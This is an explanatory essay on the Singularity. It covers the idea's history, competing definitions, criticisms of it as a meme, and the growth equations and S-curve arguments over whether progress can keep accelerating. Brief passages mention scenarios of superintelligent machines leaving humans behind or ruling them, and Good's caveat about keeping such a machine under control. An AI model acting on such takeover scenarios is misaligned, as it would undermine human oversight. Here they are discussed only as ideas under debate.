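# The Singularity as a popular idea: common criticisms, and the difference between working for it and waiting for it

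## What people mean by the Singularity

The Singularity is a predicted period or moment of technological change so fast and deep that human life afterwards no longer resembles life before it. In most versions, the cause is greater-than-human intelligence, either in machines or in people enhanced by technology. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit or has no defined value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, and writers on technology adopted it as a metaphor. They have never agreed on what the metaphor means. Some mean that change becomes enormously fast, and others mean that nobody can predict what happens after a certain point. In 2026 several heads of AI companies announced that the Singularity had begun, but they did not agree on what it was.

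### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the term appeared in print in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark does not mention thinking machines. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who later made the word popular, interpreted von Neumann as referring to ordinary progress. For Vinge himself, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, 1993).

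The idea of the superhuman machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

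Vinge used von Neumann's word for the arrival of a machine like Good's, first in a magazine column of 1983 and a novel of 1986, then in the essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He thought superhuman intelligence might also arise without such a machine. A large network might "wake up" together with its users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. He expected drastic change by analogy with the difference between animals and people. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run a "what if" in their heads. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. He expected them within about thirty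 years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers with his 2005 book *The singularity is near*, subtitled "when humans transcend biology". His argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each stage of technology supplies the tools for a faster next stage. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress instead of a hundred. Kurzweil put much of his emphasis on the accelerating progress that leads to a new kind of mind, whereas Vinge had emphasized the mind itself. A good deal of later confusion comes from readers who took the two views for one theory.

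### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to clear up the confusion by dividing talk of the Singularity into three schools (Yudkowsky, 2007). Within each school, he separated a modest core claim from a much bolder one.

The core claim of the **accelerating change** school is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to the coming decades, even though people intuitively expect roughly as much change as before. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil is its main advocate.

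The **event horizon** school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, starts from the claim that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far. It argues that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind and be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. You must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it will move, and by the same reasoning only a superhuman mind could foresee what a superhuman mind will do. Centauri Dreams reports that Vinge later said in a talk for the Long Now Foundation that events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

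The **intelligence explosion** is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with better brains would design better ways of improving brains. The strong claim is that this loop keeps accelerating, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction keeps growing only if each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission. Likewise, each improvement in intelligence has to lead to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each led on average to half of another, the first would yield 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, for a total of two improvements' worth, and the process would die out. At an average of 1.1, the sum has no limit, and intelligence would keep increasing until it reached physical limits.

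Yudkowsky's main point is that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who assumes that Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, will continue after the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and uses it to describe the year 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim because it predicts what minds smarter than the forecaster's will have built. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because Moore's law describes how fast human engineers improve chips, and engineers that think at the speed of transistors would have no reason to keep to that pace. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, because anyone who predicts a steep ascent that ends only at physical limits is predicting something about a world shaped by superhuman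 minds.

Yudkowsky also listed a fourth meaning, apocalyptism, which is the rumour that some technical people expect an unspecified huge event. He refused to count it as a school because it has no premises from which anything follows. He excluded one respectable definition for the same reason. An old FAQ from the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, had defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops at its fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky asked what would follow if that were true and found no answer. The test is fair, though he devised the scheme as an advocate of one of the schools in it.

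### Max More's wall and surge

The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had given a different set of three definitions of the Singularity in the exchange *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002).

One definition is the wall, or prediction horizon, beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. It corresponds closely to Yudkowsky's event horizon, but More noticed that it comes in two forms. Some people place the wall at a fixed date. Others think of it as a horizon that recedes as we move towards it, although faster progress reduces the number of years people can see ahead. Another definition, which More took from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the AI-driven Singularity, in which superintelligent AI follows immediately on human-level AI and leaves people behind, with no guaranteed place for them. This is the intelligence explosion with a grim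 outcome for humans, although in some versions the machines raise humans to their own level.

More himself favored the surge, a rapid but continuous transformation that would not happen at an infinite rate or in a single moment. Different people could be at different stages of it at the same time, and he thought it fairly likely that much longer lives would come before superintelligence. He kept the word Singularity because the transition would be very brief by historical standards and because people today could understand little or nothing of the condition it led to. He called a surge "highly likely" but not inevitable.

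The surge shares the core claim of the accelerating change school but not its strong claim, since More distrusted precise dates. He distrusted them because most projections leave out economics, politics and habit. He pointed out that companies had used computers for decades before the effect on American productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, when businesses reorganised around the machines.

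Kurzweil accepted the surge as the least that his own trends implied, but he disputed the wall. A true wall would require change to become infinite at some date, and an exponential curve is finite at every date, however steep it gets. It only looks like a wall to someone who cannot keep up. People who had enhanced their own minds could follow changes that baffle us now, and at any time somebody, perhaps a superintelligence, would understand what was going on. If Kurzweil is right, the event horizon depends on the observer and marks no particular date in history.

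More returned to the subject in a 2025 Substack series, with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August, a title that could also describe the surge.

### How people use the word now

Academic philosophers mostly mean the intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote that this process is "now often known" as the singularity and traced the argument to Good. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, says that the term is used inconsistently and that the alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, no longer uses it much. Other writers tie the Singularity to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* first describes it as the expected creation of AGI, but then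 defines it as a radical break in history set off by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans".

The heads of AI companies have meanwhile adopted the term. The most-quoted text, *The Gentle Singularity* by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman (2025), draws on all three schools. It opens by announcing that "we are past the event horizon". A few paragraphs later Altman forecasts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, so he cannot mean a horizon that blocks prediction. He describes using AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is the language of the intelligence explosion, though he says that no system is yet rewriting itself on its own. He then calls the whole development "one smooth curve", which is accelerating change. Fortune (2025) blended the schools further by explaining his event horizon as the point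 at which AI begins to improve itself.

In 2026 the statements became blunter. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* lists them in order. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk wrote on 22 July, "We are in the Singularity", and Altman said much the same in a podcast three days later. These claims differ. Huang thought AGI was here but dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, so he treated the two as separate ideas. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, which is more than he had claimed in his essay.

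In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. He considered four definitions and judged that AI met none of them: growth beyond human control, a merger of people with machines, a future nobody can foresee, and Good's machine that outdoes every human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, offered another reading of the black-hole metaphor, in which the event horizon has little to do with prediction. It is a point of no return that someone falling into a black hole crosses without noticing.

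At least one laboratory founder has since defined the term. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October that the Singularity had begun. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines it as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up. He quoted Vinge and called his speech *Inside the Event Horizon*, but his definition requires neither unpredictability nor a runaway loop. It comes closest to More's surge, with AI as the cause. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that a month later Silicon Valley's leaders were using the word in nearly the same way, to mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can follow. By the end of November, the word was also being used to describe current news. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, applied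 it to six days of announcements, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model.

American politics has given the related term "superintelligence" a second meaning. In the technical sense, it is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for artificial intelligence. When Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he meant the technical sense and not the president's. The two are easily mixed, even in Wang's own posts. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces one in which he praises Meta's part in the "SI Accords", meaning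 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported on this voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits in September 2026, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The agreement's name is not evidence that the government thinks a superintelligence exists.

### Why a criticism has to name its target

A reader's comment under More's August 2025 post shows the confusion that arises when people don't specify which Singularity they mean. The reader asked why productivity does not reflect technological change if that change is accelerating. American productivity grew by 110 percent between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1 percent a year) but by only 79 percent between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7 percent a year), whereas smooth acceleration would imply faster growth in the later period. A reply, apparently by More, conceded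 that recent decades do little to support the Singularity "as a smooth exponential" but noted that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend.

The reply is correct. The productivity figures count against accelerating change, but not against an intelligence explosion, which is a claim about what happens once machines can design better machines. No machine could do that between 1985 and 2020, so figures from those years would not show an explosion even if one were coming. By the same reasoning, fast decades are not evidence for an explosion either, and Kurzweil's charts of computing power, however accurate, cannot show that one will happen.

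A critic of the intelligence explosion has to challenge the feedback loop in which AI systems improve themselves. Thorstad (2022) does this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He rejects the thesis that self-improving AI systems will soon be many times, even thousands of times, as intelligent as an ordinary person, arguing that it depends on implausible assumptions about growth. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the dispute is over whether each improvement will keep leading, on average, to more than one further improvement. Thorstad could be entirely right about this even if technology kept accelerating smoothly.

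Evidence in favour needs the same sorting. The Business Times' opinion piece *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) relays an estimate that the research group METR published in early November: on certain benchmark tests, Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as a year before. According to the estimate, the difference comes from AI's own help with the work, not from extra computing power. If the estimate holds, it is good evidence for the core claim of the intelligence explosion, that there is a loop in which AI speeds up AI development. The strong claim needs more evidence, because a single doubling of pace is compatible with every outcome that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts as recursive self-improvement. Intelligence might "explode", AI might speed progress up by some multiple, or the gains might soon fizzle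 out.

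## What it means to call the Singularity a meme

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene* for a unit of cultural evolution, as a gene is a unit of biological evolution. Memes spread when people copy them from each other. A commenter under Skepticblog's *Memes and the Singularity* gives the example of a pop song. You hear the chorus, remember it with a note or two wrong and sing it in front of a friend, who picks it up too. People sing catchier songs more often, so those songs spread further, whether or not their lyrics are true.

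Other commenters there doubt that memes are a useful concept at all. Ideas have no clear boundaries, and their meaning depends on what else a person believes, so two people who use the same word may not share the same meme. For example, a reader of Kurzweil and a reader of Yudkowsky have both copied the word "Singularity" and roughly the same story, in which machines change everything soon, but they hold different theories.

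### A description and an accusation

In the neutral sense of the word, calling the Singularity a meme means only that people pass the idea on, which is true of every idea anyone has heard of, including correct ones. Someone can call the Singularity a meme and still expect it to happen. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who studies memes, argues that computers are close to copying, varying and selecting information without human help, which would make them a new kind of replicator after genes and memes. Skepticblog points out that this is very similar to what Kurzweil predicts.

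More often the label is an accusation that the idea spreads because it is exciting rather than because it is true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known version of this charge on the website Edge, in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015). He defined the Singularity as the moment when AI surpasses its creators and takes over the world, and called it "a meme worth pondering". He thought it had the two marks of an urban legend, which are enough scientific plausibility for a listener to grant that it could happen in principle, and a thrilling punch line ("We'd be ruled by robots!"). He compared it to the story that a person who sneezes, belches and farts all at once will die. After decades of exaggerated claims about AI, Dennett would have expected people to treat the Singularity as a parody, but a few "illustrious converts" had made it hard to laugh off. He named Elon Musk,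 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers. He worried more that the alarm distracts people from the danger of handing control to machines that are not competent to have it.

Research on real urban legends supports the part of Dennett's comparison about how stories spread. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, studied legends that evoke disgust and found that people were more willing to pass on the more disgusting ones. Chip Heath summarised the finding in Stanford Magazine's *Legendary Subjects* by saying that people choose such legends "not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons". The Singularity inspires awe and fear more than disgust, so applying the result to it requires a small extrapolation.

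The comparison is weaker as an argument that the Singularity will not happen. We know the sneezing story is false because of what we know about the human body, not because people repeat it. Dennett grants that the Singularity is plausible in principle, and his short essay doesn't examine the feedback loop that the intelligence explosion depends on. His definition also includes the robot takeover, which is the story's punch line. More's surge, a rapid but continuous transformation, has no takeover and makes a much duller story.

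Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, accepts that one version of the Singularity is a meme but rejects the label for the rest. He uses "singularity meme" for the version in popular films such as *Terminator*, where a hostile machine sends killer robots after humanity. He uses "singularity hypotheses" for the versions that scientists and philosophers defend. Nearly all of these reject the robot uprising, and the danger they describe comes from machines that are indifferent to people rather than hostile. Eden complains that critics often attack the plot of a film and think they have answered the hypothesis. He had co-edited a volume of essays for and against the Singularity and was defending the debate, but his complaint is fair against anyone who thinks "ruled by robots" is the whole claim.

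### What makes the idea easy to pass on

Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) review five kinds of content that help a story spread: information relevant to survival, information about other people, strong emotion, mildly counter-intuitive ideas, and agreement with stereotypes. The Singularity has at least three of these. It concerns human survival, it stirs strong emotion, and a machine that thinks is strange enough to remember but easy to picture.

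The name helps too, partly because it is vague and so suits more people and more periods than a precise one would. The novelist Ramez Naam complained in a debate with the futurist George Dvorsky that different people use the word "and mean very different things by it" (Dvorsky and Naam, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*). The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued, half in jest, that the Singularity already happened, in the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. His checklist includes unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting transformation of human life, and vast inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies. The New Atlantis, which reprinted the passage, objected that a Singularity that can happen without our noticing can't be the one its believers hope for. Believers do hope for more, but the word alone doesn't rule out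 Shalizi's reading.

People attach very high stakes to the Singularity. Naam mocked the way they offer it as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty alike, but supporters have made equally sweeping claims in earnest. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of what supporters of the Singularity believe and do, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to end death, pain and every other evil permanently. The near date makes the promise personal, since Vinge's thirty years and the usual later guess of about 2045 both fall within the lifetime of many readers. Yudkowsky mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he would like them to stay that way until the Singularity came, a hope that makes sense only if it is expected soon.

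Science fiction has spread the idea from the start. Yudkowsky, for example, first came across the word in a paragraph by Vinge in his story collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. Yudkowsky went on to found an institute named after it and to write his own account of what it meant. Ideas still pass between fiction and research. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) published a short story imagining a good singularity, along with the text of a lecture he had given on living with the success of AI.

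Famous converts spread the idea differently, because a listener can trust their judgement without following an argument. Dennett names three, including Chalmers and Musk. Chalmers had published a long paper that sets out the reasoning step by step, so a reader can check it. A warning from Musk gives the reader no reason to believe it beyond his reputation. Many famous executives announced the Singularity in 2026, but they gave very little reasoning.

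### How far it has spread

There is limited evidence of how widely the idea is known. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports a survey of 2,203 American adults in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Two in five said they were aware of "AI singularity", which the pollster defined as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. About three in five were concerned about AGI and the possibility that it could reach that point.

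Such answers don't show settled beliefs. Seven in ten respondents thought current AI tools could achieve AGI, but only three in five had seen, heard or read anything about AGI. At least one in ten respondents therefore gave an opinion on something they hadn't heard of before the survey. The definition also matters, because a person can expect machines to exceed human intelligence without expecting an abrupt break in history.

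Newspapers offer a longer record. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched thirty years of the New York Times, more than three million articles, and paid workers to label over 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots. One label marked the hope that the Singularity would bring benefits such as immortality, and another marked the fear that it would replace or kill people. They describe no clear trend for either label, but they do describe one for the fear of losing control of AI, whose share of AI articles more than tripled from the 1980s. Even that fear had only 231 mentions in all, and they warn that some of their data are sparse. They also found that the Times associated AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, well before Kurzweil's book.

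The largest number comes from the Reddit forum r/singularity, which has about four million members according to The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a directory page from late November 2026. About 3.4 million of them joined in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had just become popular, and only 223,000 joined in 2026. The forum gained 21,000 members in July 2026, when Musk and Altman declared that the Singularity had arrived, but that was about the monthly average for the year. If these third-party figures are right, people came for the new AI products, and the announcements made no visible difference. Joining the forum also doesn't prove that someone believes in the Singularity. The directory lists more recent posts under the topics "Hate", "Tired" and "Worst" than under "Singularity".

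Researchers have studied these forums, but to answer other questions. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) collected the last 500 posts from r/singularity, along with posts from forums on Buddhism, Christianity and chatbot companions, to learn how people turn to chatbots for comfort. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) sorted Reddit comments about AI by topic and found that AI's consciousness and intelligence drew the most discussion. Neither paper counts the people who expect a Singularity.

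These numbers limit how far one can take a complaint by the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder. *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (Schroeder, 2011) reported a view, common among planners who study the future, that the Singularity had hardened from one scenario into a whole way of thinking, with its own culture, champions and institutions. It had begun as a shocking alternative to the orthodoxy and had become "the very orthodoxy itself". Such planners usually write several scenarios at once, often four, so that no single one passes for a forecast. Schroeder compared planning instead for a "default future", the one everybody assumes will happen, to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

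Schroeder objected that the idea crowded out other ideas, though he did not claim it was false. He proposed a rival called the Rewilding, in which intelligence, however great, is not the main driver of change and artificial systems grow more like natural ones. His complaint is believable as a description of science fiction writers and professional futurists in 2011, but it was premature as a description of the public, since r/singularity gained only about 8,000 members in all of 2013. It fits 2026 better, now that several of the people who build AI talk as if the Singularity were the only possible future.

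### Supporters and their word

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky distinguished the Singularity-event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, from the Singularity-meme, the idea of it in people's heads. An earlier definition had described a Singularitarian as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky instead defined a Singularitarian as someone who acts to make the event happen, so spreading the meme alone was not enough to qualify.

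He still cared about the meme, and one stated purpose of his principles was to shape it. He feared that a concept this powerful could be "easily distorted, or even hijacked" by two groups. Mystics might identify the Singularity with a religious apocalypse, and he asked anyone who held such a view to mention it at most once. Others might want a private Singularity that gave them godlike powers and left the rest of humanity with nothing. If that version took over, he wrote, outsiders would be right to call Singularitarians Nazis.

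Yudkowsky's organisation was then called the Singularity Institute, and by "singularity" it meant the intelligence explosion. *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity Institute*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says that after Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller most people took the word to mean accelerating change. It describes a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", skipped the summary and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves. One reader of the post knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another objected that these anecdotes were a poor basis for an expensive change, and others thought the name attracted useful people.

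In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that the new name suited a shift towards technical research. When it opened its new website a month later, MIRI described the change as a move away from "movement-building". Its mission stayed the same, so the new name did not mean it was giving up the belief.

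Other supporters came to similar conclusions. Dvorsky was convinced that machine superintelligence would come, but he agreed with Naam that the word "Singularity" had lost its meaning and said it was time to replace it with terms such as "machine intelligence explosion". The economist Ted Chu was more divided. In *What Is the Singularity?*, Chu (2014) was glad that a "catchy word" was opening people's eyes to a post-human future, but he thought it also suggested a frightening future in which ordinary people had no part.

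### Does popularity count as evidence?

Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false, but it does change how much evidence their belief provides. Suppose an idea like the Singularity has an 80 percent chance of becoming popular if it is true. If it is so exciting that it would have the same chance if it were false, its popularity is not evidence either way. If false ideas of this kind became popular only 20 percent of the time, its popularity would multiply the odds in its favour by four. If Dennett's comparison is right, the Singularity is close to the first case. Copying weakens the evidence further, because a thousand people who took the belief from one book add little to the evidence in that book.

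The same reasoning applies to jokes against the Singularity. "The rapture of the nerds", a joke that likens it to a religious prophecy, is short, funny and easy to repeat, so it would have spread whether or not the comparison was fair.

The atomic bomb shows that a true idea can spread in the same way. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which the fate of civilisation is at stake. He got some of the physics wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for days. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. The idea later gained a prominent convert in Albert Einstein, who signed a letter about it to President Roosevelt in 1939. A critic in the 1930s could have accurately described how the idea spread by calling it a scientific romance with a thrilling punch line, but would have been wrong to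 conclude that a bomb was impossible. Measurements settled the question in 1939, when Szilard and others found that each fission of a uranium nucleus released, on average, more than one new neutron, so a chain reaction could keep growing.

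## Can progress keep accelerating?

The case for accelerating technology depends on how much faster research goes once its own results give researchers better tools. For a long time nobody had measured this, so supporters argued from equations and charts of past growth, and critics replied with general reasons why growth must slow down. Rough estimates now exist for AI research, some implying that growth would accelerate and others that it would fade.

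### The equations behind the law of accelerating returns

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its present size. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from CITP, a Princeton research centre, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1 percent a year, so the interest grows with the balance. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that exponential growth looks flat in its early stages, so people have always expected the future to resemble their present.

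Kurzweil set out the mathematics in his exchange with Max More. He assumed that the computing power a fixed sum of money buys, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, so V = aW. He also assumed that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, since people use computers to design computers, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, the same equation that describes a bank account earning compound interest. Knowledge grows exponentially and becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

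Kurzweil believed that real growth was faster than exponential. In his data, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by about 2000. He attributed this to spending on computers, which also grows exponentially and speeds up the growth of knowledge, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. Such a curve is called a double exponential, and it still never reaches infinity. The one Kurzweil fitted to his data has computing power doubling about every 15 months in 2000, every 8 months in 2050 and every 4 months in 2100.

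The roboticist Hans Moravec thought Kurzweil too cautious. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) reasoned that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If a better algorithm halves the work, a better chip layout doubles the speed and a better circuit fits twice as many components into the same space, three additions to knowledge make computers eight times as powerful. Computing power would then rise exponentially with knowledge. As long as people do the research at a steady pace, computing power would follow Moore's law. Once computers do the research, knowledge and computing power would both become infinite on a definite date.

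Moravec soon called this assumption "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of it takes more computation. He and Kurzweil therefore looked for the weakest assumption that still leads to infinity. Suppose V = W^p, where the exponent p stands for how strongly knowledge increases computing power. Leaving out the constants, dW/dt = W^p. Dividing both sides by W^p and integrating from a starting level W0 gives the time at which knowledge reaches any level W:

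t = (W0^(1−p) − W^(1−p)) / (p − 1)

If p is greater than 1, the term W^(1−p) shrinks to zero as W grows without limit. Knowledge therefore becomes infinite at a finite time:

t* = 1 / ((p − 1) × W0^(p−1))

If p equals 1, growth is exponential. If p is less than 1, knowledge keeps growing but its growth rate falls. With W0 = 1, the results are:

| Exponent p | Knowledge at t = 5 | Time at which knowledge becomes infinite |
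|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 12 | never |
| 1 | about 148 | never |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | t = 10 |
| 2 | already infinite | t = 1 |

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, although it may be far away. If knowledge would take 20 years to double at its starting pace, an exponent of 2 puts the singularity 20 years away, 1.1 puts it 200 years away, and 1.01 puts it 2,000 years away. No chart of past computing power is precise enough to distinguish 1.01 from 1.

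Kurzweil pointed out that an exponent of 2 is easy to reach if both the power of each computer and the number of computers are proportional to knowledge, because total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge. He didn't expect a literal infinity, and assumed that the formulas stop applying just before that point. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated that by "singularity" he meant an event horizon that is hard to see past. Still, he told More that the difference between the wall and the surge comes from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

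Others questioned the assumptions. In the mailing-list discussion *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and thought that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. Another participant complained that such equations were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

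Economists study a quantity very close to p: the number of times output doubles when research input doubles. Once AI does the research, a value above 1 means that each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the value for AI software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the equation above, setting p to 1.2 leads to infinity at t = 5, setting it to 3.6 leads there before t = 0.4, and setting it to 0.4 never does.

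They consider it about 50 percent likely that better software alone could sustain acceleration, about 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and about 90 percent if robots build the chip factories. These estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war, and are based on the history of human research, which may be a poor guide to research by machines.

### Do all such curves flatten?

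The physicist Theodore Modis objects that exponential growth never lasts. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that every natural growth process eventually turns out to follow an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply freely at first, then more slowly as the grass runs short. In the standard equation, dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M), growth depends on both the number of rabbits, X, and how far that number is below the ceiling, M. While X is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. By the time X reaches 13 percent of M, the curve is visibly different from an exponential.

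Modis used this to estimate how much growth remains. He thought a process below about 10 percent of its ceiling can't have a serious effect on society. Growth that already matters but still looks exponential would therefore level off at about 7 to 14 times its current size, which he considered too little for a Singularity.

His own examples show how easily such an estimate goes wrong. For Moore's law, he expected at most another eightfold increase in the number of transistors on a processor. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson chip, had about 3 billion. In 2024 Nvidia announced Blackwell, an AI processor with 104 billion transistors on each of its two pieces of silicon, more than thirty times as many. The comparison is not exact, because a graphics processor packs transistors more densely than a chip like Poulson, but the increase is hard to reconcile with an eightfold limit. Modis also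 thought that American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population. By 2024 the Pew Research Center found well over 90 percent of American adults online.

Exponential growth cannot last forever. The share of people who use the internet cannot pass 100 percent, and a civilisation cannot expand faster than light, so the matter and energy it can reach grow at most with the cube of time. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Modis replies that the series of small curves itself forms a large S-curve with a ceiling. He is right, but we can't work out how high the ceiling is just from knowing that it exists.

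Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate how high the S-curve for AI could go. They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. They think it could rise by about 13 orders of magnitude (ten trillion times) through software, another 6 through chip design and another 5 through chip production, not counting energy collected in space. The total is a factor of 10^24, compared with Modis's 14. But each past advance in ability on the scale of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so 24 orders of magnitude would yield only about eight more. Those could change the world a great deal, though growth would still level off.

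Modis (2026) makes a newer version of the argument in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He lists fourteen milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and treats them as equally important. He also assumes that the shorter the wait until the next milestone, the more complexity a milestone added per year. The results closely fit the rising side of a bell curve, so he concludes that AI arrives near the peak and that change will soon slow down.

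The evidence for the slowdown is thin. Modis fitted the curve to the first thirteen milestones, and its peak falls between the thirteenth and the fourteenth, so none of his data points lies on the falling side. His choice of milestones also matters, because he combines AI, big data and social media into one, and counting them separately would shorten the recent gaps. Modis had accused Kurzweil of lacking scientific rigour, but he too extends a curve beyond his data.

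The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that technology as a whole has been speeding up. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of computing. Readers answered with long lists of later inventions, from heart pacemakers to the internet. These lists cannot settle the matter, because there is no agreed way to weigh a pacemaker against an antibiotic. Nordmann's objection remains serious, and it fits the slowdown in American productivity growth that began in the early 1970s, although growth picked up again from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s.

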